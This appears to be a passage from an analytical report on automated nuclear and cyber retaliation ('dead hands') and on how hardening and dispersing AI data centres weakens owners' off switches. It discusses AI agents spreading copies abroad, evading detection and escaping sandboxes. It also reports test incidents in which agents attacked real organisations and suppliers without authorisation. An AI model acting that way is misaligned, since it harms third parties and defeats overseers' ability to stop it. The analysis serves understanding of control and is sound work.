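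Khalin deserves to be taken seriously because he worked on the equipment and was writing for former missile officers, some of whom would notice a mistake. A colonel named Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the bunker had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials, and Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) documents large purchases of materials for it, including steel and cable. Neither source settles the main question of whether an officer has to approve a launch.

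"Automatic" may also mean less than it seems to. Silo missiles could already launch without their crews after a signal from the command rockets, and Yarynich had to clarify years ago that people in a protected command post still made the decision that started this process. Khalin may be describing an improved version of the same arrangement. Even if he means that the whole sequence can now run automatically, that would not show that there is a plan to use it that way. His newspaper is a veterans' quarterly, and its first issue of 2026, published on rvsn.info (2026), combines articles on military history with Defence Ministry press releases. A state would not normally announce a change of nuclear doctrine there, but it might be glad to let a frightening claim appear.

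Podvig sees no sign that the work on the bunker has changed the basic principles of Russian command. He also rejects the idea that Russia has "reactivated" the Dead Hand, since nobody ever switched it off. Khalin's statement makes it plausible that Russia has equipment able to run the whole sequence, but it is much less certain that Russia has authorised anyone to use it this way.

### Why keep a deterrent secret?

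The Soviet Union's Perimeter system entered service in 1985 but, by IEEE Spectrum's account, became an open secret only in 1993. For about eight years, the public did not know about a system that might have discouraged an American attack on the Soviet leadership. *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation when Perimeter became widely known in the West, takes its title from a joke in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr Strangelove*, in which the Soviets have built a doomsday machine but not yet told anyone.

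The secrecy makes more sense if Perimeter was meant mainly to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader warned of incoming missiles has a few minutes to decide whether to fire before they land. If he believes that his country cannot retaliate afterwards, he has a strong reason to fire at once, even though the warning may be false. A backup system he trusts lets him wait to see whether anything explodes. Podvig writes that the main Soviet approach since the early 1970s had been to absorb an attack and then retaliate. A secret backup supports that approach just as well as a public one does.

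Hiding the system also made it harder to attack, because its rockets and command posts would have been obvious targets. Outsiders have since learned where some of them were. The Bulgarian news report *Денят на Страшния съд* places an earlier generation of command rockets near the village of Yurya, a location known from data Russia and the United States exchanged under arms treaties.

Belyakov's memorandum fits this explanation. The automatic version, which the Soviet Union did not adopt, came with a plan to notify the enemy, while the version with officers stayed secret. We would expect this difference if the automatic version was mainly for deterrence and the other mainly for resilience, although Soviet habits of secrecy could explain part of it.

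Russian officials now talk about Perimeter much more openly. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* quotes the commander of the missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, confirming in 2011 that the system existed and was on combat duty. It also reports that Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of the Security Council, publicly reminded Russia's adversaries of it in August 2025. Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?* relays a news agency report on an interview with the retired general Viktor Yesin, under a headline about the system's modernisation. Russia now has an interest in making Perimeter sound formidable, which is another reason to be cautious about Khalin's claim.

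### The American proposals

The United States once built a device that left less room for human choice than Perimeter did. Early B-52 bombers carried a system that would detonate their nuclear weapons if the crew was incapacitated and the aircraft fell below a preset altitude. War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* cites it as a precedent. Once the system was armed and the crew was dead or unconscious, it would have been at degree 5, though each device controlled only its own aircraft's bombs.

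Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, the American deterrence specialists who wrote that article, first proposed an American dead hand in 2019 and returned to the idea about five years later. Their main concern was that a president might have less than ten minutes to understand a warning, review the options and choose, without ever having practised, because presidents do not take part in the regular exercises. They proposed putting AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons.

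After an election, the president would work through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the AI would process warning data faster and, during an attack, show the president which of those responses fitted best. In automatic mode, the AI would detect incoming weapons, match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorise the chosen response without asking the president. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary. The plan is very close to the proposal in Belyakov's memorandum, with AI added.

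In the automatic mode of Lowther and McGiffin's design, the president would have chosen the responses months or years earlier, but the AI would decide whether an attack was under way and which scenario it resembled. This makes it hard to accept their claim that the design avoids giving AI the authority to decide. A real attack might resemble none of the scenarios. The article also does not describe any way for the president to cancel a response after the AI has authorised it.

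To prevent errors, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before an assessment went forward, and a person would step in if they disagreed. If each of three algorithms mistook a harmless event for an attack once in 100 times, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong together only once in a million times. But if they had the same blind spot, for instance because they had all learned from similar simulations, they could all be wrong together close to once in 100 times. Resolving a disagreement would also require reaching a person within minutes, and the system is supposed to remove that need.

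Lowther and McGiffin also take comfort from the fact that none of about three dozen American nuclear weapons accidents since 1950 caused a nuclear detonation. But those weapons had several safety features that were all there to prevent an explosion, whereas a dead hand in automatic mode has to launch when its conditions are met. The record of false alarms would therefore be a better guide to its risks.

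Some of their critics favoured a cautious use of AI in NC3. The follow-up article quotes two of them, Philip Reiner and Alexa Wehsener, who objected both to dismissing the subject as crazy and to calling vaguely for an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". In September 2019, Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said he strongly supported military AI in general but opposed its use in nuclear command and control.

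Time is short, but this is a weaker argument for automatic retaliation than Lowther and McGiffin suggest. American missile submarines at sea can survive an attack on the mainland and fire later, so a president who does not retaliate within ten minutes can still do so afterward. Most of the benefits they describe, such as faster warning and a president who has rehearsed, are also available in manual mode. Automatic mode can also retaliate when nobody answers, and it makes the threat harder to take back. Lowther and McGiffin admit that a president might refuse to choose responses in advance, but reply that nobody can know until someone tries.

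### Leaving instructions for people

North Korea has announced a policy of automatic retaliation but has not shown that it has a machine to carry it out. In September 2022 its parliament passed a law requiring a preplanned nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command and control of its nuclear forces. In 2023 it wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution.

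The law sets a lower threshold than Perimeter does, because the leadership only has to be in danger and nothing has to explode on North Korean territory. But "automatically" could refer to a computer or to officers who must fire without waiting for permission, and the law does not specify which. It also gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces, so he has reason both to fear decapitation and to keep launch authority away from his subordinates. Publishing the law takes little effort and may frighten an enemy whichever meaning is intended. North Korea is near degree 4 if officers would carry out the strike, and at degree 5 if a machine would do so with no one able to veto it.

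To prepare for the loss of the British government, each new prime minister writes identical letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four nuclear missile submarines. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government. The options are generally thought to include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

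Britain's letters of last resort pre-delegate retaliation without automating it. The submarine crew would have to carry out the orders themselves, and the prime minister could not withdraw them after death. The arrangement also relies very little on a commitment to retaliate, because the prime minister may have ordered the crew not to, and no rival can find out. Britain evidently expects a chance of retaliation to be enough to deter an attack.

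The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes how American and Israeli strikes in 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader and much of the command of the Revolutionary Guards, the kind of loss that all these arrangements are meant for. The Guards had prepared for it since the 2000s with a "mosaic" defence, in which provincial commands can fight on if Tehran is destroyed or cut off. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the doctrine spreads authority among many human commanders. That makes the force harder to paralyse, but it can also make a ceasefire harder for a new government to enforce, because every unit has to receive the order and obey it. The doctrine alone does not show how much freedom each commander had to fire missiles during the war.

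### Where each state left a person

| Case | What leaders feared | What can run without a new order from them | Who still decides | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Perimeter | Decapitation | Checks, relay of the order, silo launches | Officers in a command post | About 4 |
| Russian "automatic" mode, as Khalin's claim is usually read | Decapitation | The whole sequence, once activated | Leaders, in advance | 5, unconfirmed |
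| American proposal | Too little time to respond | Detection, choice of response, authorisation | President, in advance | 5 in automatic mode |
| North Korean law | Attack on the command system | Unknown | Unknown | 4 or 5 |
| British letters | Destruction of the government | Nothing | Submarine commander and crew | No automated system |
| Iranian mosaic defence | Loss of leaders and contact | No automation documented | Local commanders | No automated system |

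Fear of decapitation has led states to change who may order retaliation far more often than to automate the decision. The Soviet Union automated the parts of retaliation that required instruments or a surviving radio link and trusted a few chosen officers with the rest. Britain and Iran relied on people throughout. A ruler who trusts his officers less than Soviet leaders trusted theirs would find this solution less attractive and might consider a machine safer.

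Perimeter stayed secret for about eight years, so another state could have a more automated system that outsiders don't know about. The known cases also mostly involve nuclear weapons, and a government that requires an officer to approve a nuclear launch might not require one for a cyberattack.

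## Could AI-run cyber retaliation be built to outlast attempts to stop it?

A state could probably build an AI system that launches a cyberattack after its leaders are dead and part of its own network is down. In public tests, current AI models complete long attacks on weakly defended networks. But no public evidence shows that such a system could reliably identify the attacker or run for months on computers its owner does not control. Spreading onto other people's computers would also make the system much harder for its owner to stop.

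### The idea of a cyber dead hand

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states will want military AI cyber agents, which plan and carry out cyber operations entirely on their own. One attraction is that such an agent could serve as a "cyber dead hand", retaliating without human input if an attack kills the leadership or cuts the country off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar expect this to appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

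Dubber and Lazar base their case that such an agent is feasible on the "kill chain", a model from the arms company Lockheed Martin that divides a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information to achieving the final aim. They found AI tools that could do each stage nearly unaided except the last, where the attacker has to decide what to do with the access it has gained. They conclude that the main task left is to combine these tools. They also think the result could be catastrophic, because software can copy itself and carry on, whereas a rogue armed drone runs out of fuel and ammunition. They concede that there is no public evidence that anyone has deployed such an agent.

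The argument about the dead hand is the least developed part of the paper. It is one paragraph long, relies on an analogy with nuclear deterrence and gives no example of a government that wants such a system. The kill chain also leaves out much of what a retaliation system has to do. If the government with the four cyber-defence sites also wanted them to retaliate, the system would first have to detect an attack, identify the attacker and decide to respond. The kill chain would matter only after those steps, and the system would then have to keep running while the enemy tried to shut it down.

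### Detecting an attack and naming the attacker

Perimeter's sensors looked for nuclear explosions, which few other events resemble. A cyberattack is harder to recognise. When a power station stops, the cause may be an enemy, a criminal gang, a faulty update or a storm. In *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, Wilson and Donnelly write that software already exists that spots intruders and isolates infected machines, but they warn that defensive AI may overreact to harmless events. It may also miss real attacks. Dubber and Lazar list four breaches, including a leak at AT&T in 2024, in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without timely detection.

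The newest AI models help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems. In a two-week trial, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used several of them to search a copy of AISI's research platform for flaws. They found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Work like this makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it does not help a government decide whether a blackout was an act of war.

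A state could make detection harder to defeat by putting sensors at many sites, so that an enemy could not disable them all. But when a sensor stops reporting, the cause could be an attack or a fault, and Perimeter's planners faced a similar ambiguity over lost contact with the leadership. If the system ignores lost signals, an enemy can avoid detection by cutting the sensors' cables before it attacks.

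Identifying the attacker is harder still. Attackers can work through computers in other countries, and their tools are weak evidence of who they are. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversaries can copy and reuse a cyber weapon. Code that matches a rival's earlier attacks may therefore have come from an imitator. Even if an attack is correctly traced to computers in a particular country, that country's government may not have ordered it. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

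A system that is usually right can still blame the wrong country often. Suppose a rival government is behind 5 of every 100 serious incidents, and the system correctly identifies all five but also blames that government for 5% of the other 95. It will then blame the rival about ten times and be wrong nearly half the time. Automatic retaliation also gives a third country a reason to fake evidence, because it could provoke a conflict between two enemies by imitating one of them.

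Hardening measures such as generators and spare copies keep the system running but do little to help it identify an attacker. A site that has lost contact with the intelligence services must act alone with less evidence about who attacked.

### Deciding whether to retaliate, and when to stop

A computer can easily apply a rule such as "if this country attacks the grid, attack its banks". The usual argument for leaving the decision to a machine is speed. Wilson and Donnelly argue that cyber conflict moves too fast for people to exercise meaningful control. Speed is a good reason to let software block an intruder, but a weak reason to automate retaliation, just as it was for the American nuclear proposal, because a surviving government can respond later. Fear of decapitation is a better reason, though the state could instead give officers the authority to retaliate, as the Soviet Union did.

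A cyber retaliation system must also judge when it has done enough, because a cyber campaign can go on for months. A nuclear dead hand mostly avoids this problem, since there is little left to decide once missiles have been launched. Bahrami and colleagues note that even human teams have struggled to measure the damage their attacks do, partly because there is no accepted method for measuring it. A system at degree 5 might misjudge the damage and keep attacking after a new government had agreed to a ceasefire.

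Hardening at this stage means making it difficult for an enemy to influence the decision, for instance by requiring signed orders. But if the signing key were lost, the system would also reject a ceasefire order.

### Why cyber weapons make poor commitments

A missile in a silo will probably still work in several years, but a cyber weapon depends on a weakness in somebody else's network, which a routine software update or change in settings may remove without either side noticing. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote in a 2017 report quoted by Bahrami and colleagues that cyber weapons cannot be stored "with confidence that they will work when needed".

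Revealing the weapon makes this worse, because it shows the rival what to repair. A state can prove it has nuclear missiles by testing one and keeping the rest, but if it proves that it can get into a rival's power grid, it may lose that access. Bahrami and colleagues also cite the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who argues that attackers who improve the speed, intensity or control of a cyber operation tend to lose some of the other two. In 2023 the US Defense Department acknowledged that cyber capabilities held in reserve have little deterrent effect on their own.

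Bahrami and colleagues think AI can change this, because a system that constantly searches for new weaknesses would not depend on any single one. The state could reveal or use some of them and still threaten retaliation. The threat would be credible because of the system's record of always finding another way in.

Suppose, for illustration, that a state has secret access to 20 important networks in a rival country and loses 10% of it each month. After a year, it has only about six left. If an AI finds two new ways in each month, the total stays at 20. But if the rival uses AI to repair its networks and the monthly loss rises to 20%, the total falls towards ten. The state cannot be sure which networks it can still access, and it cannot easily check without risking discovery.

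Defensive AI has improved quickly too. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, automated systems searched 54 million lines of code. They found 86% of the flaws the organisers had planted, up from 37% a year earlier, and repaired 68%. Bahrami and colleagues still expect attackers to stay ahead for now, because an attacker needs only one way in and can choose the time, the target and the method, while rules and procurement slow defenders down. Their point about timing applies less to retaliation, because the rival decides when the exchange begins and can repair its systems, disconnect some of them and put its defenders on alert just beforehand.

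The best real-world evidence that access can last comes from attacks on Iran that Bahrami and colleagues attribute to Israel. In October 2021, one attack disabled about 80% of the country's more than 4,300 petrol stations. Iran then had two years to protect them, yet another attack in December 2023 disabled about 70%. Bahrami and colleagues infer that AI made this kind of long-term access manageable, largely because they think people could not monitor so many targets at once, but the 2021 attack predates ChatGPT. The attacks are better evidence that a skilled state can keep or regain access to a weaker state's systems, and they do not show that a machine can do so after the people who ran the operation are gone.

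### How well AI can carry out the attack

The evidence that AI could carry out the attack itself is much stronger. AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network it built. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover by an AI model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same Anthropic model did better and also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial network.

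OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The security company Irregular tested Astra independently, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with OpenAI's previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol.

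| Test | Earlier or weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 (AISI, April) | Claude Opus 4.6: 16 | Mythos Preview: 22 |
| The Last Ones, complete takeovers (AISI, April and May) | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 | Newer Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, complete takeovers (AISI, April and May) | Mythos Preview: none | Newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
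| Attacks on real software and hardware (Irregular) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 of 226 | Astra: 86 of 226 |
| Long multi-stage attacks, average success (Irregular) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | Astra: 59% |
| Avoiding detection, average success (Irregular) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 51% | Astra: 52% |

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-protected network. The model starts with access, nobody tries to stop it, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it cannot be sure Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. It plans to build ranges with active defenders, but its list of publications to late October 2026 contains no results from one.

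Even modest resistance from defenders could greatly reduce a model's chance of completing all 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, a model that finished six attempts in ten would succeed at each step about 98% of the time. If defenders cut that to 90%, it would finish only about one attempt in thirty. This is a rough estimate, since real attackers can retry and go around obstacles, but it shows that a score on an undefended range is a poor guide to performance on a defended one.

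Astra's results come closer to real conditions because its targets included widely used products. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra took 29 hours to successfully attack a version of a browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's experts supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. However, Astra had up to 64 helper agents and the source code, while a state attacking a rival's custom-built control system might have no source code to study.

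Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion, reporting no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Neither Astra nor its predecessor solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The difference may come partly from the test conditions and partly from what each company counts as hardened. Astra barely improved at avoiding detection, which may be the most important result for a dead hand because a retaliation system would have to hide its access for years.

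A state that wanted such a system could not safely rely on Astra, because OpenAI restricts Astra's most advanced cyber functions and could withdraw it. The state would need to run a model on its own machines. In July 2026 AISI found that recent open models, whose files anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match the more recent jump in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If they do, the small powers Dubber and Lazar have in mind could get much of the technical ability without training a model themselves.

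### Staying alive after the owner's networks are hit

Perimeter's command rockets can transmit launch orders when communication lines are broken, but a cyber dead hand needs a network connection to its targets, and the enemy may have cut it. A state could prepare for this in three ways, which differ in how they affect its own ability to switch the system off.

| Preparation | Main weakness | Can the owner still stop it? |
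|---|---|---|
| Several sites at home with spare routes abroad | The enemy may cut every route | Yes, if people can reach the sites |
| Programs hidden in the rival's networks that act when messages from home stop | A lost connection looks like an attack; access expires | Only while messages get through |
| Copies of the AI on computers in other countries | The copies need suitable hardware and may be found | Only if every copy receives and accepts the order |

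The hidden programs would not need a large AI model, because the planning would be done beforehand. They would work much like the automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet planners rejected. They could not look for new ways in if the rival repaired its networks, so AI would lose much of its advantage in this design.

Dubber and Lazar worry mainly about copies abroad. An AI could divide itself among many machines, keep duplicates of each part and replace whatever defenders removed. They argue that defenders would have to find every fragment and might never be certain they had found them all. Dubber and Lazar admit that running a model across scattered computers is slow and hard to coordinate, but they expect well-resourced states to overcome these problems within a few years.

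One reply to the objection that defenders would notice files as large as a model's is that huge transfers went unseen in past breaches. This shows that a model could be moved secretly, but running it secretly is harder. A capable model needs powerful chips for as long as it works, and the chips' owners have reason to notice unauthorized use because they pay for the electricity and want to use the chips themselves. An idle copy is easier to hide but cannot keep searching for new access.

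Tests of whether AI can copy itself are less advanced than tests of whether it can attack. In spring 2025, about a year before Mythos Preview, AISI published RepliBench to detect early signs of the abilities needed for self-replication. In March 2026, AISI added a benchmark that tests whether agents can break out of the isolated environments they run in. These benchmarks can show that a model has some of the necessary skills, but not that it would survive for months while companies and governments hunted for it.

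Spreading copies of the model also risks giving the weapon to the country it is meant to deter. Bahrami and colleagues argue that a rival who captures one piece of AI-made malware learns little, because the system that made it can produce another. But a rival who captures a complete copy of the model has that system. Dubber and Lazar warn that somebody could rebuild such an agent from the model files alone.

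### Limits built into the weapon

The limits built into a cyber weapon matter more if its owner may be unable to stop it. WannaCry and NotPetya, two malicious programs that spread around the world in 2017, show what can happen when those limits are inadequate. Each was only a few hundred kilobytes and could not adapt, but together they caused more than $14 billion in damage. Dubber and Lazar use them to show that software can spread easily without intelligence. Retaliation is harder, because the system has to damage one country without harming its neighbours.

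The attacks on Iran were more restrained. According to Bahrami and colleagues, the program that disrupted the railways in 2021 spared the servers behind passenger displays. The attackers also left some petrol stations working and warned the emergency services. In 2022, they used a steel plant's cameras to check that the floor was clear before causing a spill of molten steel. Some of these limits were in the code, but others depended on people watching what was happening.

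A state could give an AI system a list of permitted targets and a stop date, neither of which would require further contact. A stop date would leave the owner a limited off switch even at degree 5, though a rival who learned the date could wait for it. The target list is less dependable, because the system might not keep to it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In September, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

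Unlike a conventional program, which follows the routes written into it, an AI that finds new access is useful as a deterrent because it can choose routes that nobody planned. Some of these may run through a hospital or a company in a country outside the war.

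## Does protecting AI data centres from attack weaken the owner's own control?

Some kinds of protection don't weaken the owner's control. Air defences and thick concrete help keep missiles out of a data centre without changing who can turn it off. But a state that spreads its computing over several sites has to stop all of them to switch its AI system off, like the government with the four cyber-defence sites. The United Arab Emirates, where Iranian drones hit two data centres in March 2026, is leaning towards spreading its computing over several sites.

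### The attacks in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE. Another drone exploded near a third AWS centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre standards body, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

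AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that the region keeps running if one zone fails. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE. Bahrain lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. Amazon admitted in September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

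Iran justified hitting Bahrain by claiming that AWS ran US military work there. Amazon declined to comment. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) partly blames Washington for using Gulf data centres for its armed forces. Iran also had an economic motive. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) describes a strategy of responding to military strength by inflicting economic harm, which also led Iran to attack refineries and tourist attractions.

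Data centres suit both purposes because they are valuable and easy to find. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that their guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Centres built for AI are larger than the ones Iran hit and cost at least $50 billion per gigawatt of capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*.

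The threats have continued. Iran's Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 target companies in late March, and in October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned Gulf governments not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies (EnterpriseAM, *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026). *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed* (Williams, 2026) relayed a claim that cruise missiles had destroyed another Amazon site in July, but the claim is thinly sourced and unconfirmed.

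### Sabotage as a deterrent

A year before the Gulf strikes, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that states would deter one another from pursuing the most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

If one country races to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals have reason to stop it. The country may be able to dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. The rivals could begin with spying and move on to covert sabotage, such as making the project's chips fail more often. They could escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on the data centre or its power plant, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to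 AI. A country that expects these responses should hold back.

MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think they will, because burying a very large one could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get into a buried data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences that might have made a first strike look safe. They briefly suggest joint off-switches that several states could use together to stop a project.

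Critics doubt that sabotage would work well enough to deter anyone. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. A delay is a weak threat to a country that believes its survival depends on winning the AI race. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, and chips spread among several operators would be harder to hit.

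The other main objection is that nobody knows what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested attacking when a rival has thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. MIRI replies that automation increases gradually, so a rival may never see an obvious moment to act. It says states should draw the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that a missile attack is visible and it is obvious who launched it, whereas an AI project might be hidden underground or spread over many sites. The saboteur would also have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney sketch an alternative, which they admit is risky, in which the United States hardens its AI projects, conceals their progress and threatens massive retaliation against anyone who attacks them.

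Delaney quantifies the disagreement in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are one researcher's guesses, but even a 25% chance would justify precautions.

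Both sides give a racing state reasons to harden its data centres. If sabotage works, the state needs protection from it, and if burying and dispersing data centres would defeat sabotage, doing so may be worthwhile. Delaney lists hardened data centres and distributed training among the steps for anyone who would rather the United States race than give in. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states could instead agree to keep their computing centralised. That would also make it easier for each state to switch off its own systems.

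The Gulf strikes support the claim that data centres are easy to damage. They are much weaker evidence that a state would bomb a rival's AI project in peacetime, since Iran was already at war and hit commercial cloud services.

### What governments have announced, funded and built

Governments are planning more protection than they have built. According to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report based on six anonymous sources, the UAE is revising its plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. Instead of a single 26-square-kilometre site, the campus will probably be a network spread across the country. Officials are considering building some centres underground and putting the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is going as planned.

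| Project | Announced or reported | Funded | Built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed or underground UAE campus | Under consideration; no final plan | Only the first phase, at about $30 billion | First phase under construction on one site |
| US Army data centres with their own power | Call for proposals at nine bases | Conditional deals for two earlier sites | None reported |
| Buried AI modules for the US military | Partnership between two companies | No contract reported | Surface modules only |
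| Data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves | Already in use | Yes | Yes, in the United States, China and Europe |

Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, reports that the US Army will lease land to developers and will consider only data centres with their own power supply. Soha's *Bị người dân khắp nơi xua đuổi, các trung tâm dữ liệu*, a Vietnamese report, describes the two earlier deals, at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. It presents the programme mainly as a way to attract private money and secure backup electricity for the bases, so the programme is poor evidence that the Army fears missiles. Power will be hard to provide. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* found that nearly every candidate site lacked the generating capacity for a gigawatt-scale centre, and that the energy equipment would cost about as much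 as the centre itself.

The buried modules come closest to the kind of system this question is about. ServerNews' *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных* describes two companies' plan to bury AI modules using a truck-mounted drilling rig and link them so that no critical task depends on a single site. The companies say that a buried module could be isolated from outside networks and keep working when everything on the surface has failed. This is a sales pitch for a system they have not yet built, and it does not explain how the owner would stop it.

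Technical limits also affect which systems a state can disperse. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that the chips that train the largest models must exchange data constantly, so moving them apart slows training. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and each site can have a complete copy. Dispersal is therefore easiest for systems already in use, which are also the ones a government might need to stop quickly.

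### What each measure does to the off switch

If a site has its own power supply, the owner can still shut it down as long as the owner's staff control the generators. On the American bases, the Army's staff might not control them, because a private developer may run both the power plant and the data centre on land leased from the Army. Unless the lease gives the Army the right and the practical means to stop the computing, the Army may have to persuade the company or send in soldiers. Emergency services also need a way to cut the power, as they did when fires broke out at the Amazon sites.

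Burial weakens the owner's control less. A bunker has few entrances, which makes it easy to guard and easy to find, and the owner can send a stop order by cable. But an attack may cut the cable and block the entrances, leaving the owner unable to get in until someone digs them out.

An owner that disperses its data centres can still shut down every site, but it needs trusted staff at each one or a reliable link to it.

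Spare copies of an AI model are harmless while they are switched off, but the owner has to know where they all are. Amazon's customers got through the loss of its Bahrain data centres if they had backups elsewhere, and a government will want backups of any model it depends on. To shut the model down, it can stop the running copies and keep the spares, provided nothing starts the spares automatically. Deleting every copy is more certain but cannot be undone, so officials who suspect a false alarm will hesitate to do it. The UAE has let some organisations move data abroad despite its strict rules, but a copy held abroad is also subject to a foreign government.

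Automatic failover, in which other sites take over the work of one that stops, conflicts most directly with the off switch. Mike Chapple, an IT specialist at the University of Notre Dame, says in WTOP News that data centres shift work between them every day, usually without anyone noticing. The software may treat a deliberate shutdown as a fault and restart a misbehaving AI at another site. To keep control, the owner needs a shutdown order that applies to the whole system and overrides the failover software. Designers have to include this deliberately, and it is the order an enemy would most want to forge, because it stops everything.

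Isolating a data centre's network keeps hackers out, but it also prevents the owner from stopping the system remotely, so someone in the building has to do it. This works well in peacetime, when the duty engineer can walk to a switch, but it works badly if the building is cut off and the people inside are dead or refuse to act.

Computers in orbit would be even more isolated. Drones could not reach them, though a state with anti-satellite weapons could still destroy them. Engineers could not reach them either, so the owner would depend entirely on a radio link to control them. If that link failed, the owner might have to shoot the satellites down, unless they were designed to shut down when they lost contact.

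### Five sites and one stop order

Dispersing a system across several sites weakens the owner's control, but it also makes the system harder for an enemy to disable. Suppose a system runs at five sites, any one of which can keep it going, and an enemy has an 80% chance of disabling each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, compared with 80% for a single site.

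The owner's stop order also has to work at all five sites. If it has a 95% chance of working at each site, it stops the whole system only 77% of the time. If the chance at each site is 99%, it stops the whole system 95% of the time.

| Chance of stopping the whole system | 1 site | 5 sites | 10 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy, 0.8 at each site | 80% | 33% | 11% |
| Owner, 0.95 at each site | 95% | 77% | 60% |
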